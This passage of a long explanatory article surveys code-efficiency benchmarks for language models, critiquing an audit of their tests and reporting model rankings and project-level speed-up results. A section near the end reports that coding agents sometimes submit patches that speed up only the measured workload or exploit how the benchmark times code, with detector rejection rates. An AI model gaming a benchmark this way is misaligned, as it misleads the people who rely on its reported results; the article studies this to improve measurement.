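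| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2 | 17.8 | 17.0 |

The order of the models stayed the same, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 4.6 points with the original tests to more than 26. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current models.

With DeepSeek-V3.1's tests, the share of all 4,614 comparisons in which the model's program was faster rose from 7.07% to 29.26%. The paper's conclusion reports significant improvements in 22.19% of the evaluated cases, but 22.19 is the increase in percentage points.

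The new tests may also make the models' code look more efficient than it is. The agents write and repair the tests using the baseline's code, so the inputs are likely to be ones on which the baseline is slow. The tests would tend to leave out other inputs on which a model's program may be slow.

### Weaknesses of the audit

Le and colleagues describe the 1,444 remaining pairs as statistically indistinguishable, but their method doesn't support this. They tested only whether the optimised version was faster, so one that ran ten times slower also counts as "no difference". Pairs are also counted this way if the optimised version failed a test the baseline passed, or if a run timed out. The results tables do not separate these cases from pairs of equally fast programs. When the team compared average run times across whole benchmarks, the p-values were often close to 1, which in a one-sided test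 means the optimised versions tended to be slower.

This matters most for EffiBench, which supplies 65% of the tasks. Le and colleagues used programs written by GPT-3.5 Turbo as its optimised versions, but in EffiBench the human solutions are the fast ones, and the benchmark measures the models' programs. Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct programs took more than three times as long as the human solutions, and that each version of the model solved fewer than half of the problems. If Le and colleagues used one of those sets of programs unchanged, more than 500 of the 1,000 pairs contained a wrong program and could not have counted as different. Leaving out EffiBench barely changes the overall result, though. In the other three benchmarks, 38 of 538 optimised versions (7.1%) were significantly faster.

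The audit lists 164 tasks for ENAMEL, the same number as in HumanEval, but Qiu and colleagues had removed 22 of those. The removed tasks take constant time, so a faster algorithm can't help much on them.

Le and colleagues also probably ran their audit on HumanEval's small original tests instead of the ones ENAMEL replaced them with. Qiu and colleagues list task 40 among ENAMEL's hard problems, and their tests grow in size to stop slow algorithms, which a list of six elements cannot do. Since 34 of HumanEval's reference solutions are too slow for ENAMEL's time limit, the audit should have found a clear difference on about 34 tasks, but it found one on 11.

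The same probably happened with EvalPerf. The benchmark's website, EvalPlus' *Evaluating LLMs for Efficient Code Generation*, describes 118 tasks, each with a computationally challenging generated input. Because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks with at least four speed clusters, the slowest correct programs need at least about twice as many instructions as the fastest on these inputs. The short nested lists that Le and colleagues describe don't match this description.

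The origin of EvalPerf's optimised versions is also unclear. The audit describes them as human-optimised, but Liu and colleagues collected the reference solutions from 21 open models.

The audit's criticism is therefore strongest for EffiBench and Mercury. Its description of EffiBench's ten-character texts matches the example generator in the EffiBench paper, and Qiu and colleagues had already found that both benchmarks' tests were mostly random. For ENAMEL and EvalPerf, the audit mainly confirms that HumanEval's and MBPP's tests are useless for measuring speed, which is why the two teams wrote new inputs.

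### Checks before trusting an efficiency benchmark

The audit and its own mistakes suggest several checks, most of which take little work:

1. Look at the largest input for each task and at how long the reference solution takes on it. This also shows whether the software has loaded the right tests. According to PyPI's *ENAMEL*, the benchmark's page on the Python package index, users who want to reproduce the published results have to download the tests as a separate file.
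2. Run a naive solution and a good one on the same inputs, for a few tasks where the better algorithm is well known. If the benchmark gives them similar scores, its inputs are too small or too easy.
3. Score a full set of solutions that are correct but not written for speed. On ENAMEL's leaderboard, HumanEval+'s reference solutions get an eff@1 of 0.517, and the expert's solutions define a score of 1. If ordinary solutions score close to the maximum, the benchmark leaves no room to recognise better ones.
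4. Compare each program with itself. At a 5% threshold, about 5% of these comparisons should come out as significant. A much higher share suggests that the measuring software treats the two programs differently, as EffiBench's appears to do with generated programs and reference solutions.
5. Use a test that can find a difference in either direction, and count slower, wrong and timed-out programs separately.
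6. Require a minimum speed-up, such as 10%, as well as statistical significance, because 30 steady timings can make a negligible difference significant.
7. Include inputs that are hard for each of the programs under comparison.
8. Check that the time limit works. PyPI warns that ENAMEL's software may be unable to stop a program that catches errors inside an endless loop, because the program also catches the signal to stop. This happened with two of the model-written programs that EvalPlus had published.

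## What efficiency benchmarks have shown about models

Most of the audit's criticism does not apply to ENAMEL's expert-written inputs, so ENAMEL's 2024 results are a good starting point for asking whether correct programs also tend to be fast.

### Correct programs are often slow

Qiu and colleagues tested 30 models with ENAMEL. GPT-4, the strongest commercial model in the study, had a pass@1 of 0.831 but an eff@1 of 0.454. A program as fast as the expert's scores 1 for efficiency, and a wrong program scores 0, so GPT-4's correct programs averaged about 0.55.

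HumanEval's own reference solutions score 0.455 on the same scale, about the same as GPT-4. The people who wrote those solutions had little reason to make them fast. GPT-4 scored well below an expert who was looking for the best algorithm for every task.

Qiu and colleagues used two subsets of the tasks to find where the models fell short. On 20 hard tasks where speed depends mainly on the algorithm, the models struggled to design advanced algorithms. On 75 tasks where speed depends mainly on how well the program implements its algorithm, they rarely optimized the implementation.

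HumanEval's task 109 shows how much the choice of algorithm can affect running time. The task is to decide whether a list can be sorted by rotation, which means repeatedly moving the last element to the front. The HumanEval+ reference solution checks every rotation, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. The expert's solution reads the list once, treating the first element as following the last, and counts the places where a number is followed by a smaller one. In 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 there is one such place, between 5 and 1, so some rotation sorts the list. If there are two or more, no rotation can.

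A year later, Qing and colleagues reported that the best of 26 models reached only about 62% of human efficiency on EffiBench-X. That score also counts wrong programs as 0. Dividing it by pass@1 gives the average for correct programs alone:

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Time score (%) | Average time score of correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8 | 61.3 | 84 |
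| Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 62.2 | 88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2 | 47.8 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 24.5 | 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.1 | 17.0 | 47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems, but its correct programs were much slower relative to human-written programs than those of three models that solved fewer. Part of the difference may come from the extra problems it solved, which were probably harder to solve efficiently.

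Qing and colleagues also sorted the causes of slowness in three models' programs:

| Cause | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor choice of algorithm | 29.9% | 37.1% | 28.0% |
| A clumsy implementation | 28.2% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Repeated computation | 22.9% | 22.9% | 29.5% |
| Slow reading or printing | 11.4% | 17.5% | 5.3% |
| An unsuitable data structure | 7.6% | 6.2% | 8.2% |

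They conclude that the choice of algorithm is the dominant problem. It is the largest single cause for two of the three models, but it accounts for less than 40% of cases for all three. The rest come mostly from programs that use a sensible algorithm but implement it wastefully, which fits ENAMEL's finding that models are weak at both algorithm design and efficient implementation.

The gap between model-written and human code was also wider in some languages than in others. DeepSeek-R1's correct programs averaged about 90% in Python, 93% in Ruby and 89% in JavaScript, but 82% in Go, 81% in C++ and 71% in Java. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures follow the same pattern. GPT-4o's correct programs averaged 78% in Python but 33% in C++.

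Qing and colleagues suggest that models have learned better ways of optimising widely used scripting languages. Start-up time may also contribute. If Python takes a while to start, the same delay is added to both programs' times, which moves the ratio towards 1. But start-up time cannot be the whole explanation, because Java also starts slowly and DeepSeek-R1 did worst in Java.

### Whether better models write faster code

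The newest evidence on correctness and speed comes from two studies of 13 models each. In one, Kadam compared the models' pass@1 on recent contest problems with their scores on other measures. Models that solved more problems also tended to write more secure code (correlation 0.95) with fewer maintainability issues (−0.96). Pass@1 correlated only weakly with the efficiency scores, at 0.22 for EvalPerf's DPS_norm and 0.15 for Mercury's Beyond.

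Rua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between pass@1 and speed on both of PerfArena's sets of tasks. Neither result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few models, correlations of 0.22 and 0.59 are compatible, and both allow for a modest link between solving more problems and writing faster code.

Kadam's efficiency figures warrant some caution. Kadam reports single-attempt EffiBench-X scores of 47.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 61.33 for gpt-oss-120b and 62.21 for Gemma 4 31B. In 2025, Qing and colleagues published the same three scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so old numbers may have ended up in the new table by mistake. The correlations above use EvalPerf and Mercury, but such an error would lower confidence in the other efficiency measurements too.

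### Size and training

EvalPerf's 2024 results suggested that larger models do not reliably write faster code or, in the paper's words, that "the scaling law fails to account for code efficiency". Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of requests and good answers, improved both correctness and efficiency. The small DeepSeekCoder model that nearly matched GPT-4 Turbo on DPS was instruction-tuned.

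Qing and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about size from EffiBench-X, because time scores rose with size within each family of models. Most of that rise came from solving more problems:

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Time score (%) | Average time score of correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 45.4 | 85 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.3 | 59.8 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.4 | 62.2 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.2 | 9.7 | 57 |
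| Gemma 3 12B | 28.3 | 15.5 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5 | 16.6 | 50 |

The largest Qwen3 model's correct programs were slightly slower than those of the mid-sized one, and Gemma 3's correct programs got slower as the models grew. Larger models also solve harder problems, so this calculation may understate the effect of size, but its results are closer to EvalPerf's than the unadjusted scores are.

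Models can also be trained directly for speed, and Mercury includes a separate set of training tasks for this. Du and colleagues compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good solutions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of solutions to favour the better one. They found DPO the more robust way to improve efficiency. A likely reason is that a slow correct program and a fast one can look very similar, and a model needs to see the pair to learn which differences matter.

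### Asking for faster code

A user can simply ask for efficient code. The EvalPerf team tried this in 2024 and found that general requests for speed changed little.

Kadam repeated the test on four models, adding an instruction that named the quality wanted. With one attempt per task, all four models' EvalPerf scores fell, by 0.2 to 5.7 points. Kadam also let the models make four attempts and used code-checking tools to pick one. The resulting scores ranged from 9.2 points lower (Gemma 4 31B) to 1.8 points higher (Claude Opus 5.5) than with a single attempt and no instruction. The drops for Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b (4.4 points) were larger than the margin of error. The instruction did not significantly improve efficiency for any model.

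Kadam tested Gemma 4 31B with 66 published techniques for improving code, 22 of which were designed to make the code more efficient. Some of these run the program, show the model which parts are slow and ask for a revision. All 22 shortened run times on EffiBench compared with a single attempt, but only 9 raised the EvalPerf score.

The two results could be compatible. EvalPerf scores rise in steps, so some of the speed-ups may not have raised the score. The improvements on EffiBench may also be small, or specific to how that benchmark measures time. Kadam therefore accepts an efficiency gain only where both measures agree.

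The techniques also use more computation than a single attempt, so a fairer comparison gives the plain model several attempts and automatically picks one. On EvalPerf, none of the 22 efficiency techniques beat that baseline by more than the margin of error, even though the baseline ranked programs by the problems that code-checking tools found, not by speed.

### PerfArena's ranking in November 2026

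PerfArena has the most recent detailed comparison of models. Rua and colleagues gave 13 models the same prompts, with one attempt per task in each of seven languages, which produced 9,455 correct programs. The paper's example prompt does not ask for fast code, so the results describe what models write by default.

The table's win probabilities are for run time, and its costs are in US cents per correct program. The models are listed in order of speed on the LeetCode problems.

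| Model | Pass@1, LeetCode (%) | Pass@1, larger programs (%) | Speed win probability, LeetCode (%) | Speed win probability, larger programs (%) | Cost, LeetCode | Cost, larger programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7 | 100.0 | 62 | 72 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 97.1 | 58 | 63 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 98.6 | 56 | 59 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 54 | 44 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
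| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98.0 | 97.1 | 53 | 65 | 2.9 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.1 | 31.4 | 53 | 61 | 1.5 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8 | 92.9 | 51 | 57 | 0.49 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 49 | 60 | 2.7 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5 | 34.3 | 47 | 31 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.1 | 74.3 | 46 | 25 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.4 | 64.3 | 43 | 39 | 0.33 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.1 | 78.6 | 39 | 29 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
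| Grok 4.6 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 39 | 45 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

GPT-6 Astra is the only model that no other model beat significantly on run time, energy or peak memory, either on LeetCode or on the larger programs. On tasks that GPT-6 Astra and the model compared with it both solved, the other models' programs took on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long to run on LeetCode, and 1.20 to 3.61 times as long on the larger programs.

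The models' pass@1 scores on LeetCode differ little, with 12 of the 13 models solving more than 90% of the tasks. Grok 4.6 solved 98.4%, nearly as many as the leaders, but its programs were the slowest. Newer models wrote faster code than older versions from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 ranks near the bottom for speed on both LeetCode and the larger programs, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second on LeetCode and third on the larger programs.

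GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain than its ranking suggests. Statistical tests found no significant difference between it and Claude Opus 5.5 on LeetCode, or between it and seven other models on the larger programs. Those seven include GPT-5.4 mini, whose win probability is only 31%. GPT-5.4 mini solved 24 of the 70 larger-program tasks, and with so few results even a large difference can be due to chance.

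GPT-6 Astra did not always write the fastest program, and each of the 13 models wrote at least one program that was the best on some measure. On the larger programs, the slowest correct solution to a task typically took 4.3 times as long as the fastest. For a program that will run many times, it can therefore be worth trying more than one model and timing the results.

Rua and colleagues generated only one program per model for each task, and at least 11 of the models produce their output partly at random, so a second run would change some of the results. PerfArena does not measure by how much. Programs that split their work across many cores also gain little on the two-core test machine.

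The measurements ended on 4 November 2026. The ranking includes Claude Fable 5.1 but not Claude Fable 5.2, and its only Google model is Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Gemini 4 was already available to Kadam.

### Differences between languages

On the LeetCode problems, a model that solves a problem in one language usually solves it in all seven. Models succeeded in every language for 89% of the combinations of model and problem, and failed in every language for another 0.5%. Their speed rankings are less consistent across languages. The rankings for any two languages agree on the order of about 75% of the pairs of models, compared with the roughly 86% expected if language made no difference.

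Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra did so in the other five languages. Claude Opus 5.5's lead was narrow in Python, where the win probabilities were 63% and 62%, and wider in PHP, where they were 68% and 55%. Rankings varied most across languages for models in the middle and little for those at the extremes. Gemini 3.8 Flash was second in C++ but tenth in Python, and GPT-5.4 mini was fourth in C++ but twelfth in PHP. GPT-6 Astra was always in the top five, and Grok 4.6 was always in the bottom three.

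A developer who works in one language should therefore look at that language's ranking on LeetCode. The ten larger programs are too few to rank models within a language.

### What faster code costs

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a correct program. GPT-6 Astra is among the most expensive models per token, but it used only 321 tokens per correct LeetCode program. GLM-5.3 Flash costs less than a tenth as much per output token but used 6,494 tokens per correct program, so its programs cost more. On the larger programs, it used about 160,000 tokens per correct program, at a cost of 36 cents, partly because it failed more than two-thirds of the time.

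On LeetCode, Rua and colleagues found no significant link between a model's cost and the speed of its code. On the larger programs, models that cost more per attempt tended to write faster code, with a correlation of 0.81. When four cheap models are excluded, the correlation falls to 0.53 and is no longer significant.

The cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote slower code than GPT-6 Astra. On LeetCode, it costs about a twelfth as much per correct program, and its code takes 1.23 times as long to run. On the larger programs, it costs about an eighth as much, and its code takes 2.76 times as long. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 cost about 2.5 times as much as GPT-6 Astra on LeetCode and about five times as much on the larger programs, but neither wrote faster code than GPT-6 Astra.

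### Memory

Benchmarks give conflicting results on how well models use memory. On EffiBench-X, the peak-memory score of each of the 26 models was 95% to 99% of its pass@1, so correct programs used almost as little memory as the best human ones. *BEST* tested 50 models and found them especially weak at reducing memory use.

The inputs and limits probably explain the difference. Small inputs can hide wasteful memory use, as they seem to on PerfArena's LeetCode problems, while *BEST* limits memory. The *BEST* score, dual@k, measures a program's efficiency in both time and memory, so its result is the better guide for phones, sensors and other devices with little memory.

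On PerfArena's larger programs, GPT-6 Astra used the least memory, with a win probability of 65%. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the fastest models, had the lowest win probability, at 43%. Its programs may have gained speed by storing more in memory, but the evidence is thin because only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly.

### What a comparison with people now means

These benchmarks define human efficiency differently. EffiBench compares models with a popular LeetCode solution, Mercury uses a range of ordinary solutions, EffiBench-X uses the best solution found, and ENAMEL uses solutions written by one expert. A model can match one baseline and fall far short of another. GPT-4, for example, matched the efficiency of HumanEval's reference solutions but fell far short of ENAMEL's expert.

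By 2025, some models were already close to good contest solutions in efficiency. On EffiBench-X, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's median correct program was almost as fast as the best human one. Models may still be far less efficient than experts. Neither Kadam nor Rua and colleagues ran ENAMEL, so their results do not show how current models compare with its solutions.

PerfArena compares each model's code with the best program that any of the 13 models wrote, not with code written by people. GPT-6 Astra's ratio of 1.73 on LeetCode therefore doesn't mean that its code is 73% slower than a good programmer's.

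Comparing models against the fastest program any of them wrote can't reveal a weakness they all share. If all 13 models solved ENAMEL's task 36 the slow way, the fastest of those slow programs would become the standard, and every model would look close to ideal.

Rua and colleagues had practical reasons for not comparing models with human programmers. The largest open collection of LeetCode solutions in several languages covers at most 29 of their 99 problems in most of the languages, and it doesn't record who wrote the solutions. Many of the human programs for the ten larger tasks rely on features of particular processors and would not run unchanged on the test machine. But the problem set they started from includes human-written Python solutions, so they could add a human baseline for at least one of the seven languages.

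## Measuring speed-ups in whole software projects

Programmers who make software faster usually start with a working project of hundreds of files, rather than an empty function, and have to find out why a workload runs too slowly. Three benchmarks from 2025, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, give language models this kind of work. The model runs as an agent that can read files, execute commands and time its own attempts. It submits a patch that should make the workload faster without changing what the project does. The benchmarks compare this patch with one that a human expert wrote for the same project.

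Epoch AI's page *GSO* reproduces the prompt that GSO's agents receive. The prompt contains a short script that uses the project and a request to make that script run faster. The agent must keep the project functionally equivalent and make general improvements, without tuning the code to the script's inputs.

### Finding tasks in a project's history

All three benchmarks use open-source projects on GitHub where a developer once made the code faster. The evaluators restore the code from before that change and ask the agent to match the developer's speed-up.

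*GSO* used a language model to find past code changes that looked like performance work and to write performance tests for them. It kept the changes that produced large speed-ups on these tests. After a manual review, 102 tasks from 10 codebases remained, 70 of them from the Python libraries NumPy and pandas. In about 60% of the tasks, the original developer also changed code in languages other than Python, such as C. The agent sees one test, but the evaluation adds hidden ones, so a patch that speeds up only the visible test should fail.

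*SWE-Perf* started with 102,241 pull requests, timed each project's existing unit tests before and after the change, and kept only 140 as tasks. The agent is told which functions to speed up. The score is a cautious estimate of the time saved. The software shortens the old test times by 1%, then 2%, and so on until the new times are no longer significantly faster, and it records the last percentage at which they still were. If a test took 10 seconds before a patch and takes 8 after it, the score would be a little under 20%.

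Developers write unit tests to check correctness rather than speed, and those in SWE-Perf took only 0.28 seconds on average. The *SWE-fficiency* team therefore wrote a separate workload for each of its 498 tasks, which come from nine Python libraries. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write workloads, but the expert's patch made no significant difference to speed on 47% of them. Each project's own tests are used to check correctness, and the agent has to work out which of them are relevant.

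| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| What is timed | Visible and hidden tests written by a model | Existing unit tests | A hand-written workload that the agent can see |
| Score | Share of tasks with a correct patch that reaches 95% of the expert's speed | Average reduction in run time that is statistically secure | Average speed-up ratio |

### Whether the expert's patch is still faster

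These scores mean little if the expert's patch isn't reliably faster than the original code. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, ran all 740 expert patches on four types of cloud machine, three times on each. They then applied the rule that each benchmark had used to select its tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's patch faster in all 12 runs | Benchmark's own rule met in all 12 runs |
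|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

GSO's figure in the last column is low partly because nearly every selected test must run at least 1.2 times as fast every time. Its typical expert patch still cut run time by 54%. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem, because its typical expert patch cut run time by 0.03%, far less than the variation between runs.

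In SWE-Perf's original results, the experts' patches cut run time by 10.85% and the best agent's cut it by 2.26%. Most of the expert gains disappear on other machines, so this comparison is weak evidence about the gap between agents and people.

### The speed-up ratio

The speed-up ratio is the speed-up from the model's patch divided by the speed-up from the expert's patch. Suppose a workload takes 12 seconds. The expert's patch cuts it to 3 seconds, a speed-up of 4, and the model's patch cuts it to 6 seconds, a speed-up of 2. The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the model's patch produced a larger speed-up than the expert's.

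GSO's main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt is correct and reaches a ratio of at least 0.95. SWE-fficiency gives partial credit and averages the ratios with the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio.

The harmonic mean limits the effect of one huge speed-up even more than the geometric mean does. If a model's ratios on three tasks are 0.5, 0.5 and 100, the geometric mean is 2.9, but the harmonic mean is 0.75. GSO uses the harmonic mean to combine the tests within a task.

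The drawback is that very small ratios dominate the overall score. SWE-fficiency treats a patch that fails a test as if it had changed nothing, so the patch's ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speed-up, with a minimum of 0.001. If the expert made the code 1,000 times faster, a failed patch gets 0.001. A model that failed one such task and matched the expert on the other 497 would score 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

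The penalty for failing can also be very small. If the expert's speed-up was only 1.2, a patch that breaks the project gets a ratio of 0.83. A correct patch that is twice as fast as the original gets 0.5 if the expert's speed-up was 4.

Chen and colleagues found that a model's ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its SWE-fficiency score. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for a third of the weight. Without that task, the model's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

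### Scores from May 2025 to 2026

When GSO appeared in May 2025, every model solved fewer than 5% of its tasks in one attempt. Claude 4 solved the most, and GPT-4o solved none. About 70% of Claude 4's patches were correct but too slow. Ten attempts per task raised the success rate of the two models tested to only about 15%. Even when o4-mini received a written plan based on the expert's patch, it solved 5.7% of tasks in one attempt.

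Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25% on GSO, according to the benchmark's team (GSO, 2025). The next table gives the official scores, as of 30 April 2026, of the eight models that had results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency. Chen and colleagues calculated the median ratios.

| Model | GSO, Opt@1 (%) | SWE-fficiency, official score | SWE-fficiency, median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2 | 0.155 | 1.01 |
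| GPT-5.2 | 27.5 | 0.148 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5 | 0.225 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6 | 0.102 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7 | 0.116 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8 | 0.106 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9 | 0.157 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 0.031 | 0.50 |

On the median SWE-fficiency task, four of the eight models come within about 1% of the expert's speed-up. Their official scores are low because they do disastrously on a few tasks. Even the best agents reach less than a quarter of the expert's speed-up by the official scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median of 0.50 is only slightly better than the 0.44 or so that leaving the code alone would give.

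The newest GSO results, on a Stanford lab's page *GSO*, are 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.2% for GPT-5.5. Both models are older than the leaders in PerfArena's November 2026 ranking. For SWE-fficiency, the tracking site LLM Stats lists only MiniMax M3, at 0.348, on its page *SWE-fficiency*, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Contamination is a growing concern because the experts' patches are public. The GSO team's 2025 argument that scores were too low for contamination to matter no longer holds.

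### Where agents fall short

To speed up a whole project, an agent first has to find the slow code, whereas in a single-function benchmark the model has just written it. Agents often pick the wrong place. SWE-fficiency traced each expert's speed-up to the functions the expert had edited. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the model did not edit, although models edited the same files as the experts more than half the time.

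Agents also avoid low-level languages. Many NumPy functions are thin Python wrappers around C code, where the running time is spent. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini solved 21.4% of GSO's Python-only tasks but 4.0% of the others. On one task, it read the relevant C files and then tried to replace the function with a Python version.

Many of the models' patches are superficial. One SWE-fficiency task is to speed up comparisons between columns in pandas. The slow step converts the results into general-purpose Python objects. The expert removed this conversion and made the code 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped it only for columns with no missing values and made the code 2.3 times as fast, which is 0.11 of the expert's speed-up.

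Agents tend to stop at the first improvement. On GSO, three-quarters of the runs allowed 200 or more steps ended before step 100. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether there was more to gain. After an agent stopped, they started a fresh session with the agent's code and notes. The program got faster in all eight trials, by 2% to 148%.

Patches meant to speed up a project can also break it. On SWE-fficiency, the share of patches that failed the project's tests ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 mini.

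Newer agents have fewer of these problems. Chen and colleagues examined the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed their checks, with patches from ten agents for each. At least one agent matched the expert on 384 tasks. On 65 of the other 66, the best patch was correct and faster than the original, and typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speed-up. Picking the best of ten patches is generous, but the results suggest that the agents now usually find something useful and then don't take it far enough.

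### Giving the agent a profiler

A profiler is a tool that records where a program spends its time. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, built a system around one to deal with missed bottlenecks, early stopping and poor testing:

1. PerfAgent runs the workload for ten seconds and notes 100 times a second which function is running, including compiled C code. A language model condenses the result into a short summary for the agent.
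2. The agent edits the project and submits a patch.
3. PerfAgent rebuilds the project and runs the tests that the patch affects. If any fail, the agent gets the error messages.
4. If they pass, PerfAgent profiles the new code and asks the agent to continue, for up to five rounds.
5. PerfAgent keeps the fastest correct patch, which may not be the last.

On a GSO task that replaces text in NumPy arrays, GPT-5.1's first two patches added shortcuts and reached speed-ups of 1.40 and 2.36. The profiler still showed that most of the time was spent creating an object for every element, so the agent wrote a dedicated C function in its third patch, which reached 5.56. The fourth and fifth patches reached 5.87 and 5.85, so PerfAgent submitted the fourth.

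Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on GSO and on 100 tasks from SWE-fficiency, using GSO's pass mark for both. These are the percentages of tasks solved, leaving out patches that a detector judged to be exploiting the benchmark:

| Set-up | GSO | SWE-fficiency, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a standard open-source agent | 19.6 | 26 |
| OpenHands, best of five attempts | 26.5 | 68 |
| Repeated rounds with timings only | 29.4 | 46 |
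| Repeated rounds with timings and tests | 20.6 | 46 |
| Repeated rounds with timings and profiler | 34.4 | 57 |
| PerfAgent (timings, tests and profiler) | 39.2 | 74 |

The best-of-five scores are calculated by choosing the best attempt using the benchmark's hidden results, which users can't see. They are still lower than PerfAgent's, at more than twice the cost. When the prompt only explained how to use a profiler, the agent scored 16.7% on GSO, less than the standard agent. With the profiler's summaries, the agent worked in low-level languages more often, and its success rate on GSO tasks that go beyond Python rose from 11.7% to 31.7%.

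The gain depends on the model. The open model Kimi K2 improved only from 3.9% to 5.9% on GSO, because it struggled to act on the profiler's output. Deng and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1.

### Changes that help only the measured workload

Some patches make the timed workload faster without making the project faster for its users. They may fit the particular inputs in the test or exploit how the benchmark measures time. The GSO leaderboard now has an adjusted score that excludes such patches. A detector finds them by comparing each patch with the expert's patch and the tests.

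How often this happens varies widely. Deng and colleagues' detector rejected 1 of the 21 GSO tasks that GPT-5.1 had apparently solved in OpenHands, 5 of the 45 it had apparently solved with PerfAgent, and 6 of 10 for Kimi K2 in OpenHands. The rate also varies with how the benchmark gives feedback. When GPT-5.1 worked in rounds with only timings as feedback, the detector rejected 18 of 62 solutions on the SWE-fficiency tasks. After the team changed how it timed the code, the detector rejected 3 of 49.

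Cui and colleagues point out that tuning a program to a fixed workload can be good engineering, so it is unclear when such tuning is illegitimate. They ask whether the speed-up would remain if equivalent inputs replaced the measured ones. GSO's hidden tests check something close to this, while SWE-fficiency times only the workload the agent has seen.

### The software around the model

A model can write one function in a single answer, but work on a project can take hours, and the program that runs the agent determines which tools it has and how it uses them. Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent program on 12 deliberately slow codebases. No combination was best on more than four. On a text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a speed-up of 23.5 in OpenCode and 1.04 in Claude Code. Some of the difference may be luck because each combination had one run per task,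 but a project-level benchmark score reflects both the model and the agent program.

Chen and colleagues note that these benchmarks give the agent a workload or target, while engineers usually have to decide which slow operation is worth fixing.

### Systems code

PerfCodeBench, from May 2026, tests code whose speed depends on the hardware, such as data compression, parallel programs and programs for graphics processors. Jing and colleagues give the model a small test program with a fixed place for its code, so it doesn't have to search a project. A correct program's score is the time it saves over the task's slow version, divided by the time the expert's fast version saves. If the slow version takes 10 seconds, the expert's takes 2 and the model's takes 4, the score is (10 − 4) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. The speed-up ratio for the same program would be 0.5.

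GPT-5.4 wrote working code for 71% of the tasks and GPT-5 for 62%. Jing and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert on 51.8% of "comparable" tasks and GPT-5 on 61.6%. The comparable tasks can't be all the tasks, because Kimi K2.6 scores 52% on this measure although only 4% of its programs worked. If they are roughly the tasks where a model's code worked, GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert on about 37% of all tasks and GPT-5 on about 38%.

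The widest gap is between CPU and GPU tasks. GPT-5.4's code worked on 82% of the CPU tasks but only 3 of the 125 GPU tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the six models compared on the GPU tasks, with 23. Most of the GPU failures were programs that did not run or gave wrong answers, so in 2026 the GPU tasks mainly measured correctness rather than speed.

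## Comparing two models by their benchmark scores

Suppose model A passes 155 of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks (94.5%) and model B passes 148 (90.2%). A may write better code than B, but it may also have scored higher by chance, been trained on some of the tasks, or been given a prompt that suited it better. Someone choosing between the two can check these explanations in turn.

### Whether the gap could be chance

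A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a model that solves a share s of n tasks, the 95% interval is about

s ± 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

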